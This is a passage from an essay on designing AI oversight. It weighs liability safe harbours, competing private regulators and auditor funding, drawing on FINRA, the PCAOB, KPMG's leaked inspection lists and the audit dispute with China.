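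A safe harbour can also make companies spend less on safety. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm. A company that expects to pay for 40% of the harm would save $12 million in expected liability by installing the safeguard, so it does. A protected company saves nothing and will install it only if its regulator requires it. The regulator therefore has to keep its standards up to date, because companies will have less reason to exceed them.

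Legislatures could offer partial protection. Ball suggests that it could end at, for example, $500 million of property damage. In the example above, Company A would still save $60 million a year on smaller lawsuits, three times the cost of joining, and victims of the largest disasters could still sue. Alternatively, courts could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise. Ball expects that some developers would then decline to join.

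Some states already offer similar rewards for cybersecurity. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence against certain data-breach claims if they followed a recognised security standard. Connecticut protects such companies only from punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish bad conduct. Connecticut's version might suit AI because victims can still recover their losses, while companies avoid the least predictable damages.

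Ball also thinks a certificate would help developers win corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, and that this could matter more to developers than a fine. A regulator could also inspect companies with a good record more lightly. These rewards take nothing away from victims, but they may not be enough to make a careless company join.

### When a company should lose it

Ball's exceptions for reckless, deceitful and grossly negligent companies seem right, but they make the protection less valuable. A victim can still sue and argue that an exception applies, and the company has to pay lawyers to respond. Much of the $60 million in the example might remain.

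Yearly audits also leave a gap. Suppose Company A passes an audit in January and switches off a misuse filter in March to save money. A criminal exploits the missing filter in June, and the auditors find out the following January. Ball doesn't specify whether withdrawing the certificate would let the June victim sue. The withdrawal should probably apply from the date of the breach, because otherwise a company could break the rules between audits and keep its protection for the harm that followed.

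Withdrawing a company's protection retroactively might encourage it to hide breaches. To reduce that incentive, a company that reports a breach within days and fixes it could keep its protection for everything except harm from that breach. ARI would similarly shield developers that correct errors in their government filings in good faith, although it opposes any safe harbour from liability.

### Competing regulators and who pays them

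Ball wants several private regulators because competition should keep costs down and let them experiment. One might specialise in models whose weights anyone can download. But developers might choose the most lenient regulator, and the others might then relax their standards to win them back.

Ball's safeguard is that if a regulator loses its licence, all its clients lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient regulator saves Company A $10 million a year, but if its licence is revoked, Company A needs two years to get certified elsewhere and loses $200 million of protection. The lenient regulator is a bad choice if the chance of revocation is above 5% a year. If it has five clients, and each has an independent 2% chance a year of causing a scandal that ends its licence, the chance of revocation is 9.6% a year.

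But Ball sets no minimum waiting period. If Company A could move to another regulator within a month, it would lose only about $8 million, less than it saves in a year with the lenient regulator.

The commission might also hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that covered most of the industry. American prosecutors faced a similar problem in 2005, when the accounting firm KPMG admitted helping clients evade taxes. A conviction could have destroyed the firm and left only three large auditors. KPMG paid $456 million and avoided a trial. The commission would need milder penalties it was willing to use, such as fining a regulator or barring it from taking new clients.

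A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are chosen and paid strongly affects how accurately they report. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution. AI audits are harder to recheck than emissions readings, so the gain might be smaller.

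ARI proposes several of the same protections. Developers would pay into a fund run by the government regulator, which would pay the auditors. No auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer, and auditors would rotate.

ARI would also have the government do all the examinations at first, because it sees no healthy market of private auditors yet. Later, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. If their results differed markedly, that would prompt a review. The assigned auditor would act much like the second team in the opening example, which raised the share of correct flags from 47% to 88%, and developers would gain far less from choosing a lenient auditor.

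### A regulator modelled on the one for stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that brokerage firms must join and fund. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator, supervises it.

On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI. Developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but later it would be required for releasing a model in the United States. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) cites Bloomberg reporting that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind that month.

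A single body prevents regulators from competing to be the most lenient, but the industry it oversees also funds it. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies, which lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis after collecting fees from the issuers of the securities they rated. FINRA requires public members of its board to outnumber industry members, but public members can develop conflicts of interest too.

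Nguyen and colleagues would keep industry money away from the people who define what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing tools, while institutions with a record of public service would do the evaluations. Multi-year agreements would cover both funding and access, so a company couldn't quietly withdraw either after a bad result. Access would include models that the company uses only internally.

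National security is a newer problem, because a broker's accounts rarely contain anything useful to a foreign military. If evaluators discover that a model can help design a biological weapon, the finding itself is dangerous. A body with early access to every leading model would also be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues recommend three levels of disclosure from the first day: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details.

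Classified findings would complicate appeals. If the body ruled against Company A because of a secret test, the company's lawyers might not be allowed to see the evidence. Government officials could also classify an embarrassing result to protect a favoured company. A judge with security clearance should probably be able to examine both the evidence and the decision to keep it secret.

The law limits how much power a private regulator can have. In 2024, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, because the Constitution probably doesn't let a private body make such a decision alone. If Congress required AI companies to join a private regulator, a government agency would probably have to review the regulator's heaviest penalties before they took effect.

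### What happened when accountants got a supervisor

ARI names the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as its model for supervising private auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, an energy company that had hidden huge debts. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its accounts and later shredded documents. In 2000, Andersen earned $25 million from the audit and $27 million from other work for Enron, so it had a lot to lose by upsetting its client.

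Until then, the large accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another. The board replaced those reviews with its own inspections. The SEC appoints the board's five members, only two of whom can be accountants, and approves its rules and budget. Most of the board's money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, so the accounting firms can't threaten to cut its funding. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

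The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if it audits fewer. Inspectors pick some of the firm's audits, often the riskiest, and check whether the auditors gathered enough evidence. In 2024 they found serious deficiencies in 39% of the audits they reviewed, down from 46% in 2023. This shows that a licensed auditor can approve a company's accounts on weak evidence, though it doesn't mean those accounts were false.

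The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems within a year. This gives firms a good reason to act, but investors don't hear about the problems in the meantime.

The board can fine firms, bar individual accountants and revoke a firm's registration, which ends its right to audit listed companies. Its largest fine, $25 million in 2024, was against KPMG's Dutch firm, where hundreds of employees had cheated in training exams. Firms can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

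An appeal to the SEC normally suspends the penalty, and the board's disciplinary cases usually stay secret until they end. A firm can therefore keep approving accounts without investors knowing about the charges.

### The leaked inspection lists

In 2015, KPMG's American firm was doing badly in inspections and hired a board employee, who brought confidential information about which audits the inspectors would examine. Leaks from inside the board continued until early 2017. KPMG staff used the leaked information to recheck the chosen audits before the inspectors saw them. A KPMG partner reported the leak after learning that her own audit was on a leaked list. In 2019, KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC for the scheme and for cheating in internal training exams.

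An inspection can become almost worthless if the list of audits to be inspected leaks to the audit firm. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, 400 of which are deficient, and inspectors choose 50 at random. They should find about 20 deficient audits. If the firm sees the list and repairs those 20 beforehand, the inspectors will find none, and the other 380 will stay deficient. AI tests lose their value in the same way if the developer sees them first.

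KPMG could get the lists because inspectors hoped for jobs at the firms they inspected. AI auditors will face a stronger temptation, since developers pay far more than public bodies do. ARI proposes restricting moves between auditors and developers, and Nguyen and colleagues want evaluation to become a profession with stable careers. An audit body could also choose its cases at the last moment, so there would be no list to leak.

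### The threat to delist Chinese companies

For years, China refused to let the board inspect the Chinese firms that audited companies listed in New York, citing sovereignty and state secrets. In December 2020, Trump signed a law requiring the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the board couldn't inspect the company's auditor for three years in a row. Roughly 200 Chinese companies faced a possible ban.

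China agreed to inspections in August 2022. More than 30 of the board's staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining audits by two firms, and in December the board announced that it had complete access for the first time. The inspectors found serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they reviewed. Congress then shortened the three-year period to two years, so China would have less time to negotiate if it blocked inspections again.

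The threat worked largely because it was automatic. Once the board ruled that it had lacked access for long enough, no government delegates had to vote on the penalty, and diplomats couldn't easily bargain it away. It also worked because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money, and those investors could buy other shares. A government could likewise bar an AI model from sale if the audit body couldn't inspect the developer's auditor. This would be narrower than excluding a whole country's AI, but it would be hard to carry out against a main supplier.

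### The board in 2026

In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its work to the SEC. Supporters of the plan saw the board as an expensive duplicate of the SEC, while critics feared losing experienced inspectors. The plan failed in the Senate because it didn't meet the rules for budget bills.

That July, Erica Williams stepped down as the board's chair at the request of the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins. In early 2026 the SEC appointed a new chairman and three other new members to the board, whose budget for the year was about 9% smaller than the year before. The SEC can replace members at will because the Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that their previous job protection was unconstitutional. If an AI supervisor's leaders were as easy to replace, a developer facing a damaging ruling might try to delay it until after the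 next election.
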